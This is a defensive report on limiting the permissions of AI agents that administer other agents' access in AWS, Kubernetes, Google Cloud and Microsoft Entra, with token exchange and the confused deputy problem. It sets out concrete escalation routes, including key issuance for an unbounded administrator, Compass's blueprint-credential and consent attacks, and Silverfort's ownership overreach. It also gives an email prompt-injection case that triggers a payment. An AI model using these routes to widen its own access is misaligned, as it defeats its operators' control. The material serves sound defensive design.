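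Agents on AWS run under roles more often than as users. AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* gives equivalent rules for roles. It advises companies to put boundaries on the roles that developers create, and to restrict the developers themselves with service control policies. One reason is that a boundary is limited to 6,144 characters, which leaves little room for the permissions of someone who does many kinds of work. An access agent does only one kind, so its own boundary would probably fit within the limit.

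### Gaps in the example

AWS itself points out one weakness. The access agent can't open storage directly, because its own ceiling doesn't include storage. But the new-user ceiling does, so the agent can create a user with access to storage, issue a key for that user and sign in with it. AWS concludes that María in effect trusts Zhang with the company's storage. The same applies to everything else the new-user ceiling allows, so María should treat all of it as within the agent's reach, however little the agent's own policies allow.

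The rule on keys and passwords creates a larger gap. So that Zhang can help people who have trouble signing in, the sample policy lets him reset passwords and create keys for any existing user except María. Suppose the company has another administrator, Omar, whose identity has no boundary. The access agent could then escape its ceiling as follows:

1. It creates a key for Omar. Its ceiling permits this, because Omar is not María.
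2. It signs its next request with that key. AWS treats the request as Omar's and checks it against Omar's policies.
3. As Omar, it removes its own boundary, or rewrites the new-user ceiling, or gives itself any permission in the account.

The ban on editing ceilings doesn't help, because it applies to requests from the access agent and AWS treats this request as Omar's. The sample is safe on this point only if no user except María has permissions beyond the new-user ceiling. Users who aren't administrators count too. For example, if the billing reader were an existing user, the agent could issue a key for it and read the invoices.

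The sample's wording leaves two smaller gaps. María's exemption covers keys and passwords but not the statement that lets Zhang set boundaries, so the access agent could attach the new-user ceiling to María. She would lose the power to manage users, including the power to remove the ceiling. The agent would gain no permissions, but it would lock out its supervisor until another administrator or someone with the root user's credentials restored her access. The agent can also reinstate a stored earlier version of any policy except the two ceilings. If the company once gave the deployer too much access and later corrected the policy, the agent could undo the correction.

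María can close most of these gaps by listing the identities the agent may touch instead of the one it may not. AWS allows a path in an identity's name, much like a folder, so she could keep the fleet's identities under "fleet/" and let the agent create users, set boundaries and issue keys only there. The restriction has to cover renaming too, or the agent could move Omar into "fleet/" and then issue a key for him. She also has to check that every identity already under the path has the ceiling. Finally, she has to limit the agent's right to switch policy versions with a similar list, or remove that right.

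The agent can still act as the identities it creates. To prevent this, the company has to take away the agent's right to issue credentials. The agent would register the second coder, and a separate service would deliver the credential directly to that coder's program. If the coder runs under a role, AWS supplies the credentials, but the company must also stop the agent from choosing who may take on the role or, as with role-passing, what code runs under it.

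As a backstop, a service control policy can deny everyone in the account the right to edit the ceilings or remove boundaries, so the access agent couldn't do either even with Omar's key. The agent could still use Omar's other rights, so María should fix the rule on keys anyway.

### Permissions attached to resources

The grants discussed so far come from policies attached to a user or role. AWS also has resource-based policies, which are attached to a resource, such as a storage bucket or a stored secret, and specify who may use it. Some of these grants take effect even when a permissions boundary does not allow them.

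AWS illustrates this with a user named Nikhil. His permissions boundary explicitly denies access to the logs bucket, so he can't use it even if someone changes the bucket's policy to let him in. But he can read a stored password if the password's policy grants him access directly. His boundary only omits the service that stores secrets, and within a single account, an omission doesn't block a resource's direct grant to a user.

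The rule for roles is more complicated because AWS (2025) distinguishes a grant to a role from a grant to a role session, which is one period of use by whoever has taken on the role.

| Whom the resource's policy names | Boundary omits the action | Boundary explicitly denies the action |
|---|---|---|
| A user | Allowed | Denied |
| A role | Denied | Denied |
| One session of a role | Allowed | Denied |
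| Everyone, narrowed to a role by a condition | Allowed | Denied |

So María should explicitly deny whatever the fleet must never touch, since leaving it off the list isn't enough. Service control policies are stricter because AWS checks them before the resource's policy and refuses the request if they don't allow the action.

This also affects which rights a ceiling can safely allow. The new-user ceiling allows every storage action, including rewriting a bucket's access policy. The access agent could give the second coder that right without breaking any of María's rules, and the coder could then decide who can open the bucket. María meant to stop new users from managing permissions, but her ceiling only stops them from doing it through the identity system.

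### Must an administrator hold what it grants?

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running packaged programs on a cluster of machines, uses a different rule. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that a principal can generally create or change a role only if it already has every permission in that role, over at least as much of the cluster as the role covers. The same applies to role bindings, which assign a role to a principal. For example, a user who can't list secrets across the whole cluster can't create a role that allows this or assign an existing one.

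Under this rule, an access agent that grants log access, deployment rights and invoice access must hold all of them itself. It would then have the most rights to use resources of any agent, where before it had the fewest. If it were confused or deceived, it could deploy to production or copy the invoices itself, without having to grant any rights.

If an agent can grant only permissions it already has, it gains none by creating identities, so it hardly matters whether it can act as them. A ceiling instead limits what the agent may grant, regardless of what it holds. An access agent can then grant log access or deployment rights while holding almost no permissions itself, but this is safer only if it can't act as the identities it creates or changes. If it can, an attacker who controls the agent can get any permission the ceiling allows in a few steps.

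Suppose the fleet may need twenty permissions and the access agent needs two for its own work. Under the Kubernetes rule, the agent must hold all twenty to grant them. Under a ceiling, it can hold two and grant the other eighteen, but if it can also issue itself keys for the recipients, it can use all twenty.

The two rules also apply at different times. Kubernetes checks the administrator's permissions when the administrator creates or changes a role or binding. If the company later takes a permission away from the access agent, the agents that already received it keep it. AWS applies a boundary to each request, so a company that discovers a mistake can tighten the boundary in one place and limit everyone who has it as soon as the change spreads.

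Kubernetes allows exceptions to its rule. A permission called "escalate" lets a principal put any permission into a role, including ones it doesn't have. Another, "bind", lets it assign a role without having the role's permissions, and an administrator can restrict this to named roles. In the documentation's example, a user may assign only the standard roles "admin", "edit" and "view", and only within one namespace (a named section of a cluster). For an access agent, "bind" restricted to a short, fixed list of roles is much safer than "escalate", though "admin" would be a poor choice for the list.

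The rule about granting only what one holds doesn't stop indirect ways of gaining permissions, because they involve no grant. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone who can start a program in a namespace can run it as any service account (an identity for a program) there. Some principals can request tokens for existing service accounts, and the "impersonate" permission lets its holder act as another user. Kubernetes therefore recommends separate namespaces for things that need different levels of trust, and describes the boundaries inside a namespace as weak.

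The same guide warns that a new user with the same name as a deleted one can inherit any of the old user's rights that nobody removed. An access agent could cause this by accident if it retired an agent named "coder" and later registered a different agent under that name.

### Lending access to a vendor

AWS has combined the two rules in temporary delegation, which it launched in November 2025 (AWS, 2025). The feature lets a customer give Amazon or a partner company short-term access to set up or maintain a product in the customer's account. Previously, customers often created a permanent role for the vendor or did the setup themselves.

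AWS's *IAM temporary delegation* describes how a vendor can ask a customer for specific permissions for a specific period, which someone at the customer approves or rejects. The vendor receives only permissions that the approver also has, which resembles the Kubernetes rule. For example, an approver who can't access invoices can't give the vendor access to them, and has to forward the request to an administrator who can. Access lasts at most 12 hours, or four if the root user approves the request.

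Some products need access for longer, for example to keep reading a storage bucket. The vendor can then use its temporary access to create a role, but must attach a boundary to that role. The role remains after the 12 hours end, so the approver may be agreeing to access that lasts much longer than the request's duration suggests. Approvers can see the boundary before they decide.

The vendor must register these boundaries with AWS in advance, and AWS's *Understanding permissions* describes them as immutable. To get broader access, the vendor must register a new boundary and send each customer a new request. This is stronger than María's arrangement, in which an administrator can edit the ceiling and a set of denials stops the delegate from doing so. A company could get something similar for its own fleet by never editing a ceiling in place. Any wider ceiling would then be a new policy that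 a person has to approve and attach.

### Lists of roles and recipients

Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure can limit a delegate more directly, by listing the roles it may assign. In Google Cloud's *Set limits on granting roles*, an example user named Noam gets a role that normally lets him change any grant in a project. A condition restricts him to changing grants of two roles, the administrator and viewer roles for a service that runs web applications. Google Cloud refuses any change he submits that affects a role not on the list, which can contain up to ten roles. Yankulin's *Generosity Under Conditions* applies the same kind of condition to a program that sets up workloads, so that it can give them only the roles they need, such as one for writing logs.

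This limit restricts which roles Noam can grant but not who can receive them, so he could give either role to himself. He can also add, change or remove conditions on those grants, including expiry times. If the company let its access agent grant the log-reader role under the same kind of limit, the agent could grant it permanently. The entitlement in the earlier log-access example is safer because a person sets the maximum duration and the service enforces it.

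Google Cloud warns against including two kinds of role on the list. One is any role that includes the right to change grants, since the delegate could give it to itself without the condition. The other is any custom role that the delegate can edit, because the delegate could add that right to the role and then assign it. In the documentation's example, Lila should be able to assign one role and appoint other people to do the same. If she could grant the restricted administrator role to others, she could also remove the restriction from her own grant. Google Cloud's solution is to create a group, give the restricted role to the group and make Lila its manager. She can then add and remove members but can't change what membership allows.

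A company can also forbid certain grants across the whole organisation. For example, Google Cloud's *Use custom organization policies for allow policies* says that if a company bans the powerful Owner role, people can still be invited to become owners, but they get an error when they try to accept.

Azure can also restrict who receives access. In an example from Microsoft's *Delegate Azure access management to others*, an administrator named Alice wants Dara to manage access to backups. Without conditions, the usual administrator role would let Dara assign any role to anyone, including herself. Alice therefore lets Dara assign only two backup roles, and only to the Marketing and Sales groups. She could also limit Dara to one type of recipient, such as people but not programs. The rules for adding and removing access can differ, so a company could let its access agent remove any role but grant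 only two. Microsoft offers these conditions partly so that companies can automate role assignment without giving a service account full permissions.

Azure also allows the opposite kind of list, which lets a delegate assign every role except the three that carry the power to assign roles. Microsoft urges caution with this option because it doesn't cover roles that appear later. If Microsoft or the customer adds a fourth role with that power, the delegate can assign it until someone updates the condition. María's policy has the same flaw when it exempts her by name and leaves out any administrator who joins after her. An access agent that works around the clock is therefore safer with a list of what it may grant than with a list of exclusions.

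| Method | What it restricts | Must the administrator hold what it grants? | Can it restrict recipients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS permissions boundary | Actions and resources | No | Yes, to identities with the ceiling |
| Kubernetes, default rule | Permissions in a role | Yes | Only by the section of the cluster where access applies |
| Kubernetes, "bind" on named roles | Roles | No | Only by the section of the cluster where access applies |
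| Google Cloud condition | Up to ten roles | No | No |
| Azure condition | Roles | No | Yes, by type or by name |

### Harm beneath the ceiling

A ceiling must allow every grant the company might reasonably want. At any moment, most of those grants are unnecessary and some would be harmful. If the coder may sometimes need to write to the product database, the ceiling must include that right. An attacker can then plant a false ticket to get the access agent to grant it on a day when nobody needs it. The request passes every check in this section because none of them tests whether the ticket is genuine.

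The access agent could also do harm slowly, without an attacker. In its guidance for agents, AWS warns against adding permissions whenever an agent runs into an access error, without first checking whether the agent should have access. An access agent trying to be helpful might do this many times a day. If it never withdraws permissions, every agent's permissions will eventually expand to its ceiling. For this reason, AWS recommends designing permissions on the assumption that an agent may use any permission it has, regardless of the intended purpose. The ceiling should therefore be low enough that the company could accept the damage if an agent used every permission it allows.

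Combinations of rights are harder to control. Suppose the ceiling includes the right to read invoices and the right to publish files on the company's website. Each is reasonable alone, but an agent with both can publish the invoices. AWS describes a similar case, in which a compromised tool uses an agent's credentials to read sensitive files and write them to a place the attacker controls, and the agent's permissions allow both steps.

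The intersection rule can't prevent this because it checks each action separately. Reading an invoice and publishing a file are both beneath the ceiling, and the rule doesn't check whether an agent holds both permissions. Google Cloud's conditions have the same problem when roles are granted. A customer can write a condition that accepts a request to grant either of two roles but rejects a request to grant both. Google Cloud advises against such conditions because they block legitimate requests. They also wouldn't keep the roles apart, since the delegate could grant them in separate requests.

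Several narrow permissions boundaries work better than one wide one. AWS suggests writing a separate boundary for each business function and requiring every new role to have one. If one boundary covers invoices and another covers the website, no single identity can access both, whatever permissions the access agent attaches to it. But the agent that reads invoices can still send one to the agent that publishes files, and neither needs permissions beyond its own boundary to do so.

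## What do the major cloud providers let agents administer?

A permissions boundary protects only the companies that set one up. Microsoft imposes limits on every customer's agents in Entra Agent ID, its system for giving agents their own identities. It blocks agents from holding many administrative rights, even when a customer's administrator wants to grant them. AWS and Google Cloud leave almost all of these decisions to the customer.

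### Microsoft's bar on administrative rights

Microsoft Entra ID is a directory of users, groups, programs and roles that Microsoft's services check before allowing access. Each company has its own separate part of the directory, called a tenant. A role such as Global Administrator, which controls nearly everything in a tenant, can give a principal power over it. A program can also gain power through permissions for Microsoft Graph, the interface software uses to read and change data in the directory and in services such as email.

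Microsoft restricts both the directory roles and the Graph permissions that an agent can hold. An agent can't be a Global Administrator, a Privileged Role Administrator (who assigns roles to others) or a User Administrator. It also can't hold a custom role or join a group that can be assigned directory roles. In Graph, Microsoft blocks agents from receiving the permissions to manage all applications, all role assignments and all user accounts, among others, even if an administrator tries to consent to them.

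Microsoft published a fuller list of about 60 blocked Graph permissions while the system was in preview. They include rights to create agents, change group membership and reset passwords. Others allow the use of data, such as reading everyone's chats or files.

Microsoft reasons that powerful directory rights were designed for human administrators who act with care. An agent could quickly delete users or change security settings across the whole company. Scripts can act just as fast, and Microsoft lets them hold these rights, so the case for separate rules depends on agents being less predictable. Microsoft does cite agents' autonomous decisions and ability to learn.

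### One credential for many agents

A company using Entra Agent ID creates its agents from templates called blueprints. Compass Security, a security company that tested the system in May 2026, describes four kinds of object:

| Object | What it is | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | The template for a set of agents | The credentials, and a list of permissions that the agents may inherit |
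| Blueprint principal | The blueprint's identity in one tenant | Permissions for the agents to inherit, and the right to create agents |
| Agent identity | The main account an agent works under | The agent's own permissions |
| Agent user | An optional second account that works like a person's | Permissions like those of an ordinary user |

An agent identity has permissions but no credential of its own. Suppose the coder needs to read a file:

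1. The software that runs the coder authenticates with the blueprint's credential and asks Entra for a token for the coder.
2. Entra issues an exchange token, which is good only for proving that the holder is the coder.
3. The coder presents the exchange token and asks for access to the file service.
4. Entra issues an access token that carries the coder's permissions.

Anyone with the blueprint's credential can name a different agent in step 1, so in the graph of the fleet, the credential has an edge to every agent made from that blueprint. If the software company makes all five of its agents from one blueprint and stores the credential where the coder's program can read it, an attacker who takes over that program can also act as the access agent. The company can prevent this by giving the access agent its own blueprint and keeping that blueprint's credential away from the other agents.

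The shared template does have an advantage in an emergency. According to Microsoft, disabling a blueprint blocks all agents created from it and prevents anyone from creating more.

Blueprints also make permissions harder to review. An agent inherits a permission if the blueprint allows its agents to inherit it and an administrator has consented to it for the blueprint principal. Compass found that inherited permissions don't appear on the agent identity. For instance, a reviewer who opens the coder's record could see no access to user profiles, although every token issued to the coder includes it. A blueprint can also let its agents inherit every available permission for a given service, so a later grant to the blueprint principal for that service reaches all of them at once.

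### Testing the bar

Compass tried to assign 1,041 permissions across 79 services to an agent identity. Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944. Compass classifies six of the allowed permissions as dangerous, and all six resemble permissions on Microsoft's blocked list.

| Blocked | Allowed in Compass's tests | What the allowed permissions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Application.ReadWrite.All | Application.ReadUpdate.All | Changing programs' registrations, including adding credentials |
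| RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory | RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory and RoleEligibilitySchedule.ReadWrite.Directory | Giving principals directory roles, or making them eligible for roles |
| PrivilegedAccess.ReadWrite.AzureAD | Three permissions for privileged access to groups | Giving principals membership of groups, or making them eligible for it |

In a demonstration, Compass started with control of an account that owned a blueprint. Such an account may belong to a fairly junior employee. Compass used the account to add a credential to the blueprint, then signed in with that credential as one of the blueprint's agents. The agent had permission to schedule role assignments, so Compass used it to make the blueprint's owner a Global Administrator.

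Microsoft's ban on agents holding the Global Administrator role didn't help, because the agent never became a Global Administrator. The ban limits what an agent may hold, but an administrative right is dangerous mainly because of what its holder can grant to others.

An attacker needs only one of these six permissions, though they make up less than 1% of the 944 and Microsoft could block them at any time. There may be others, because Compass's assessment tool assigns risk levels to only about 80 permissions. Agents may also be able to hold new Graph permissions by default, because Microsoft lists the permissions that agents may not hold, whereas for roles it lists the ones they may.

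The role list also has gaps. Agents can't be Group Administrators, but they can be Windows 365 Administrators, and Compass points out that this role can manage security groups. If the software company controls access to invoices through a security group, an agent with the Windows 365 role might be able to add the coder to that group.

Microsoft's ban also covers only the directory. Azure, Microsoft's cloud for servers, databases and other resources, has a separate set of roles, and Compass saw no limits on assigning these to agents. An agent could be an Owner, which would let it assign Azure roles to others. The same company's access agent may therefore be able to decide who controls the production servers, even though it can't reset an employee's password.

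### Creating new agents

Microsoft's list blocks agents from creating other agents, but blueprint principals can do it. Compass found the necessary permission in every token that a blueprint principal received, even when neither the administration portal nor Graph showed consent for it. Anyone with the blueprint's credential can therefore add agents to the fleet.

This matters most when the blueprint belongs to someone else. A vendor can offer one blueprint to many customers and keep the blueprint's credential in its own tenant. In Compass's second demonstration, an attacker posed as such a vendor and sent an administrator a consent link. Once the administrator agreed, the attacker could create an agent inside the victim's tenant from outside. The agent inherited the permissions the administrator had approved, including one of the six dangerous ones, and the attacker could use the agent to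 add credentials to the company's existing programs.

A company can use Conditional Access, Microsoft's rules for deciding whether a sign-in may proceed, to block all agents or only those that look risky. Microsoft says these rules don't apply when a blueprint obtains a token to create agents, but do apply when the new agent requests access to something. A company that allows only named agents could therefore still stop an unexpected one from doing anything. Compass didn't include Conditional Access in its tests.

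### The AI Administrator role

Microsoft says in its documentation that agents can hold only lower-privileged roles, such as those for reading data, but its list of permitted roles has more than 80 entries. These include the administrator roles for email, document sharing and billing, as well as AI Administrator, which Microsoft classes as privileged.

The AI Administrator role became much more powerful in March 2026. Companies had previously needed a Global Administrator for routine work on agents, which caused delays. According to Microsoft's *AI Admin RBAC updates* (2026), AI Administrators can now create, change and delete agents and manage their credentials. They can also consent, for the whole tenant, to permissions that apps and agents request, but a more senior administrator must still approve Graph permissions that a program uses on its own authority instead of a user's.

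Compass ran about 460 tests of who can change agents, blueprints and blueprint principals, and 60 succeeded. AI Administrators and Agent ID Administrators could both do everything Compass tried on a blueprint, including adding credentials and owners. Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role specifically for managing agents. Of the two, it lists only AI Administrator among the roles that agents may hold.

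An agent that holds the AI Administrator role could therefore add a credential to any blueprint in the tenant and sign in as any agent made from it. It would be an access agent limited only by the combined permissions of the whole fleet, and it could raise that limit by consenting to more permissions. Compass doesn't report testing this with an agent in the role, so Microsoft may apply some further check in that case.

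Both parts of this problem were still present in June 2026. Microsoft's list still allowed agents to be AI Administrators, and EntraDiff's *Ai Administrator* (2026), from a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that the role still covered the full lifecycle of agents and blueprints at the end of the month. EntraDiff's *Whats New* (2026) lists several updates to the AI Administrator and Agent ID Administrator roles dated June but doesn't describe them, so a company should repeat Compass's tests in its own tenant before relying on the results.

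### A role that reached beyond agents

The Agent ID Administrator role had a more serious flaw in early 2026. Officially, it covered only agents and their blueprints. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, from the identity security vendor Silverfort, describes how someone with this role could take over programs unrelated to agents.

This happened because Microsoft made agent identities a special type of service principal, which is the identity a program has in Entra. The Agent ID Administrator role included the right to change who owns an agent identity. Silverfort believes that Microsoft's check didn't fully distinguish agents from other service principals, so the right applied to all of them.

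The owner of a service principal can add a credential to it and sign in as the program it represents. An Agent ID Administrator could therefore become the owner of the company's backup program, for example, and sign in as that program. Silverfort demonstrated this on a program with the Global Administrator role, so taking it over gave control of the tenant. The same attempt failed on application objects, the separate records that define programs, because the check there worked as intended.

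Silverfort found the flaw on February 24, 2026 and reported it on March 1. Microsoft confirmed it on March 26 and finished fixing it everywhere on April 9. Agent ID Administrators now get an error if they try to change the owner of a service principal that isn't an agent.

It is hard to say how many companies were exposed. About 99% of the tenants Silverfort examined had at least one privileged service principal, and slightly more than half used agent identities. Almost half of the tenants that used agent identities had over 100 agents. These tenants belong to Silverfort's customers, who may differ from other companies. Few had assigned the Agent ID Administrator role yet, so the number open to the attack was probably much smaller than these figures suggest.

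The company might not have noticed an attack either, because a change of owner looks like routine administration unless someone compares the role of the person who made the change with the kind of identity whose owner changed. Microsoft's administration portal also did not mark the role as privileged, although the documentation did, and Silverfort warns that companies might therefore assign it carelessly.

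When Compass later tested the two roles for administering ordinary applications, neither could control agents or blueprints, which suggests that this separation worked. However, Microsoft's guide to managing agents lists one of those roles, Cloud Application Administrator, as sufficient. A company that planned its separation of duties from the documentation alone would get a different arrangement from the one Compass observed.

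### AWS's maturity levels

AWS's guidance on agent identity describes five levels of maturity that a company can use to judge how well it manages agents' permissions. The guidance doesn't list any rights that agents may never hold.

| Level | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Agents share keys and have broad permissions, with no ceiling and no way to revoke access |
| 2. Emerging | Each agent has its own role, and the logs separate agents from people |
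| 3. Defined | Credentials are short-lived, and organisation-wide rules help stop agents from taking on people's roles |
| 4. Proactive | Every agent's role has a permissions boundary, powerful operations require temporary elevation, and policy changes trigger alerts |
| 5. Optimized | The company derives permissions from recorded use, corrects unused access automatically and stages attacks on its own escalation paths |

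Nothing here rules out an access agent. AWS expects software to make some permission changes at the highest level, since findings about unused access lead to automatic corrections. AWS doesn't specify whether a fixed rule or an agent should decide on those changes.

The order of the levels is a poor guide for a company that wants an agent to administer permissions. Boundaries on every agent's role don't appear until level 4, but an access agent needs one from its first day. The short-lived credentials at level 3 limit how long a thief can act as the access agent, but not what the agent can grant in that time. A grant can outlast the credential used to make it, so fifteen minutes is long enough to give the coder permanent access to production.

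AWS also warns that agents' permissions need more frequent review than people's, which are often reviewed only once a year or after an incident. New tools and prompts can change what an agent needs much faster than an employee's job changes. An access agent would add another source of change, so its grants would need even more frequent review.

### Google Cloud's agent identities

Google Cloud treats agents as a separate type of principal from people and from the accounts that ordinary programs use. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* lists only one fixed restriction, which concerns three old roles for storage buckets. Google Cloud lets customers appoint an agent to approve temporary access, so it doesn't object in principle to agents administering permissions.

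Customers have to set other limits themselves. Google Cloud recommends a few roles for agents, mostly for using models, reading stored files and keeping track of their own sessions. None is for managing other principals' access. A person needs a role such as Project IAM Admin to grant access to an agent, and Google Cloud's documentation doesn't exclude agents from holding that role. An access agent with that role could change any grant in the project unless the company added a condition, like the one that limits Noam to two roles.

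A company that wants something closer to Microsoft's restriction can write a deny policy, which overrides any grant. Google Cloud's sample policy stops every agent in an organisation from deleting storage buckets or creating roles. The note above the sample mentions only buckets, so a reader could easily miss that the policy also restricts an administrative right. The sample doesn't cover the more important right to assign existing roles, which an agent may still have unless the company denies it separately.

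Google Cloud also offers principal access boundaries, which restrict agents to certain resources even if someone grants them access to others. The sample confines all of a company's agents to one folder. This limits where an agent can act, whereas an AWS permissions boundary can also limit which actions it can take. An access agent confined to the folder could therefore still change permissions inside it. Hemrajani's *What's new in IAM* announced another type of policy, not yet available at the time, that can require a person's approval for sensitive actions.

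Google Cloud protects agents' credentials better than Microsoft's blueprint model does in one respect. By default, an agent's token works only in the environment where that agent runs, so someone who steals the token can't use it elsewhere. This protection wouldn't stop a prompt injection, and a developer can switch it off when deploying an agent, though Google Cloud strongly discourages doing so.

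A company can grant a role to every agent in a project or organisation, including agents it deploys later. When the company deletes an agent, the grants that name it remain until someone removes them, according to Google Cloud.

### Official guidance

National cybersecurity agencies have begun to address the question directly. The most specific advice is in Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian agency wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Several of its recommendations concern administrative rights:

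| What an agent might do | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| Change its own permissions | Prohibit it |
| Delegate to another agent without approval | Prohibit it unless the delegation has an expiry time and a record of each grant |
| Decide when a person must approve an action | Leave this to the system's designers or operators |
| Delete logs or audit records | Hold the request until a person has reviewed and approved it |
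| Behave unexpectedly | Restrict its permissions automatically |

The agencies don't directly address an agent that changes another agent's permissions. Read literally, their ban would stop the access agent from editing its own role but not the coder's. An access agent could easily get around this if it can issue itself a key for the coder, because it would then gain whatever it grants the coder. Two access agents could also widen each other's permissions without either changing its own. To work as intended, the ban has to cover every identity the agent can act as.

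The agencies' general advice is much stricter. They want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now. Drafting a proposal to withdraw an unused permission might qualify, but granting access to production wouldn't. But they also suggest that several agents could jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, with a human approver added only when the stakes are high. So they don't seem to think that people must make every decision about access themselves.

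The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advised organisations in July to start with lower-risk uses and widen agents' privileges gradually. It also recommended human approval for sensitive actions.

In the United States, NIST is still gathering views on agent identity. NIST (2026) released a draft on February 5 and accepted comments until April 2. In the draft, Booth and colleagues ask how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether the information that identifies an agent should be permanent or last only for a task. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to the description of an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST plans a project to demonstrate workable answers, so it doesn't yet offer companies a rule on which administrative rights an agent may hold.

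### Bars and ceilings compared

Microsoft's approach has an advantage over a ceiling that each customer must write, because it applies from the first day, even at companies that don't know what a permissions boundary is, and can withstand an administrator's mistake. Compass's consent attack depended on persuading one person to click, and that click would not have worked if Microsoft had blocked the permission the attacker requested.

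Its main weakness is that it identifies rights by name rather than by what they let an agent reach. Many differently named permissions can give an agent the same access, as the escalation paths in AWS also show. A better rule would block any grant that gives an agent a path to a barred right, whatever the permission is called. Microsoft is better placed than its customers to check this because it knows how its own services work, but the Silverfort case shows that even Microsoft can misjudge what a role reaches.

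The bar also applies only if the company registers its agents as agents. A language model can instead run behind an ordinary service principal, which these restrictions don't cover. Microsoft warns that disabling all agent identities could push teams towards less transparent ones, and a bar that gets in the way of useful work might do the same. Microsoft also allows service principals to own agents so that companies can automate agent management, and a program that owns a blueprint can change the blueprint's credentials.

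Because agents can't hold custom roles, a company may give an agent more power than it needs. Suppose the software company wants its access agent only to replace expired credentials for two blueprints. The obvious built-in role, AI Administrator, covers every blueprint in the tenant. The company could instead make the agent an owner of just those two blueprints, if Microsoft permits it, but an owner can also add other owners.

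For access to Azure resources, the company can do better by letting the access agent assign only a log-reading role, and only to the coder and the deployer. This uses the same kind of condition that limits Dara to two backup roles. For directory rights, the company can use Microsoft's access packages, which are bundles of group memberships, permissions and roles that can expire. An agent can request a package for itself, and an extension needs a fresh approval. The company can then keep the access agent out of the AI Administrator role and have a person decide what goes into each package.

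## How can authority be passed from agent to agent so that it only shrinks?

Limiting what one agent may do is of little use if it can ask another agent to do it instead. The planner can't open invoices, but it can ask the billing reader for one, and the billing reader can open every invoice in the company. If the billing reader answers every request, the planner can in effect read them all.

### The confused deputy

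This is the confused deputy problem, named in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form a machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in the compiler's own directory so that it could save these statistics.

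The billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The customer had no right to touch the billing file. The compiler did, but only for its own purposes, and it could not indicate whose authority it was using for a given write. Hardy found no simple check that would have helped. Blocking the billing file by name would have missed other sensitive files, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its own authority and the customer's, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

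Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its use. Instead of typing the output file's name, the customer would hand the compiler a capability for it. A customer without access to the billing records could not hand over a capability for them.

Agents make the problem worse because a request can come from text that nobody meant as a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes this instruction to a finance agent that has a valid payment credential, but doesn't mention that the user only wanted a summary. The payment service can authenticate the finance agent but can't detect that the instruction came from an email.

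### The intersection of two sets of rights

Suppose Ingrid, the engineer on call, asks the fleet why a release failed. She is allowed to read the web server's logs and restart servers. The company lets the coder read any log when it is working for someone, but never lets it restart a server.

| Action | Ingrid | Coder | Coder acting for Ingrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read web server logs | yes | yes | yes |
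| Read payment logs | no | yes | no |
| Restart servers | yes | no | no |

The last column is the intersection of the other two. If the coder's rights alone counted, Ingrid could read the payment logs by asking the coder for them. If Ingrid's rights alone counted, the coder could restart servers whenever an engineer gave it a task, and a malicious line in a log might make it do so.

Each handoff can narrow the task further. Write U for what the user may do, Sᵢ for what the i-th handoff covers, and A for what the company lets the acting agent do for others. After n handoffs the agent should have

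E = U ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ ∩ A

Each new S can remove something from E or leave it as it was, but can't add anything.

The intersection should apply action by action, not to the agent as a whole. Tymshare's compiler needed to save statistics in a file that customers couldn't write to, so limiting the whole program to the customer's rights would have broken it. Similarly, the coder needs its own authority to save its working notes and Ingrid's authority to read the logs she asked about.

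For this to work, the log store must verify that the request is for Ingrid and what the handoffs covered. It can't rely on the coder's claims, because an attacker may control the coder. Token exchange and macaroons are two ways to provide the evidence.

### Token exchange

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. An authorisation server issues a token to the program, and the service that holds the data checks the token. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), extended OAuth so that a program can trade one token for another. In the fleet it might work like this:

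1. Ingrid signs in, and the planner gets a token to work on the failed release for her.
2. The planner asks the coder to investigate and sends a token along with the request.
3. The coder presents that token to the authorisation server, together with one that proves its own identity, and asks for permission to read the web server's logs.
4. The server checks both tokens against its policy and issues a new one.

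| Field in the new token | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | Ingrid |
| Current actor | Coder |
| Earlier actor | Planner |
| Where it works | Log store |
| Scope | Read web server logs |
| Expiry | 11:00 |

The standard calls this delegation, because the token identifies both Ingrid and the agent acting for her. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the token identifies only Ingrid. The log store then can't distinguish the coder from Ingrid, so it can't apply the coder's own limits or record which of them read the logs.

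Much of the safety depends on choices that the standard leaves to whoever runs the authorisation server. The server decides whether to name the actor and how much the new token covers. The standard suggests a limited scope and a short lifetime to reduce abuse, but doesn't require each token to be narrower than the last. Ingrid's token can name a party that may act for her, and the server can check this before it issues anything to the coder. The server can also choose not to make the coder prove its identity, in which case anyone who steals a token could trade it for others.

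Requests can also cover more than they appear to. If the coder makes one request for "read" and "write" at both the code repository and the log store, the standard treats it as a request for every combination. The coder needed to write code and read logs, but a server that grants the request in full also lets it write to the logs. Two separate requests would avoid this.

### Macaroons

An agent can narrow a macaroon, a type of credential, without contacting a server. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed macaroons to replace the simple tokens and cookies that web services use (*Macaroons*, 2014). A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions (called caveats) and a signature.

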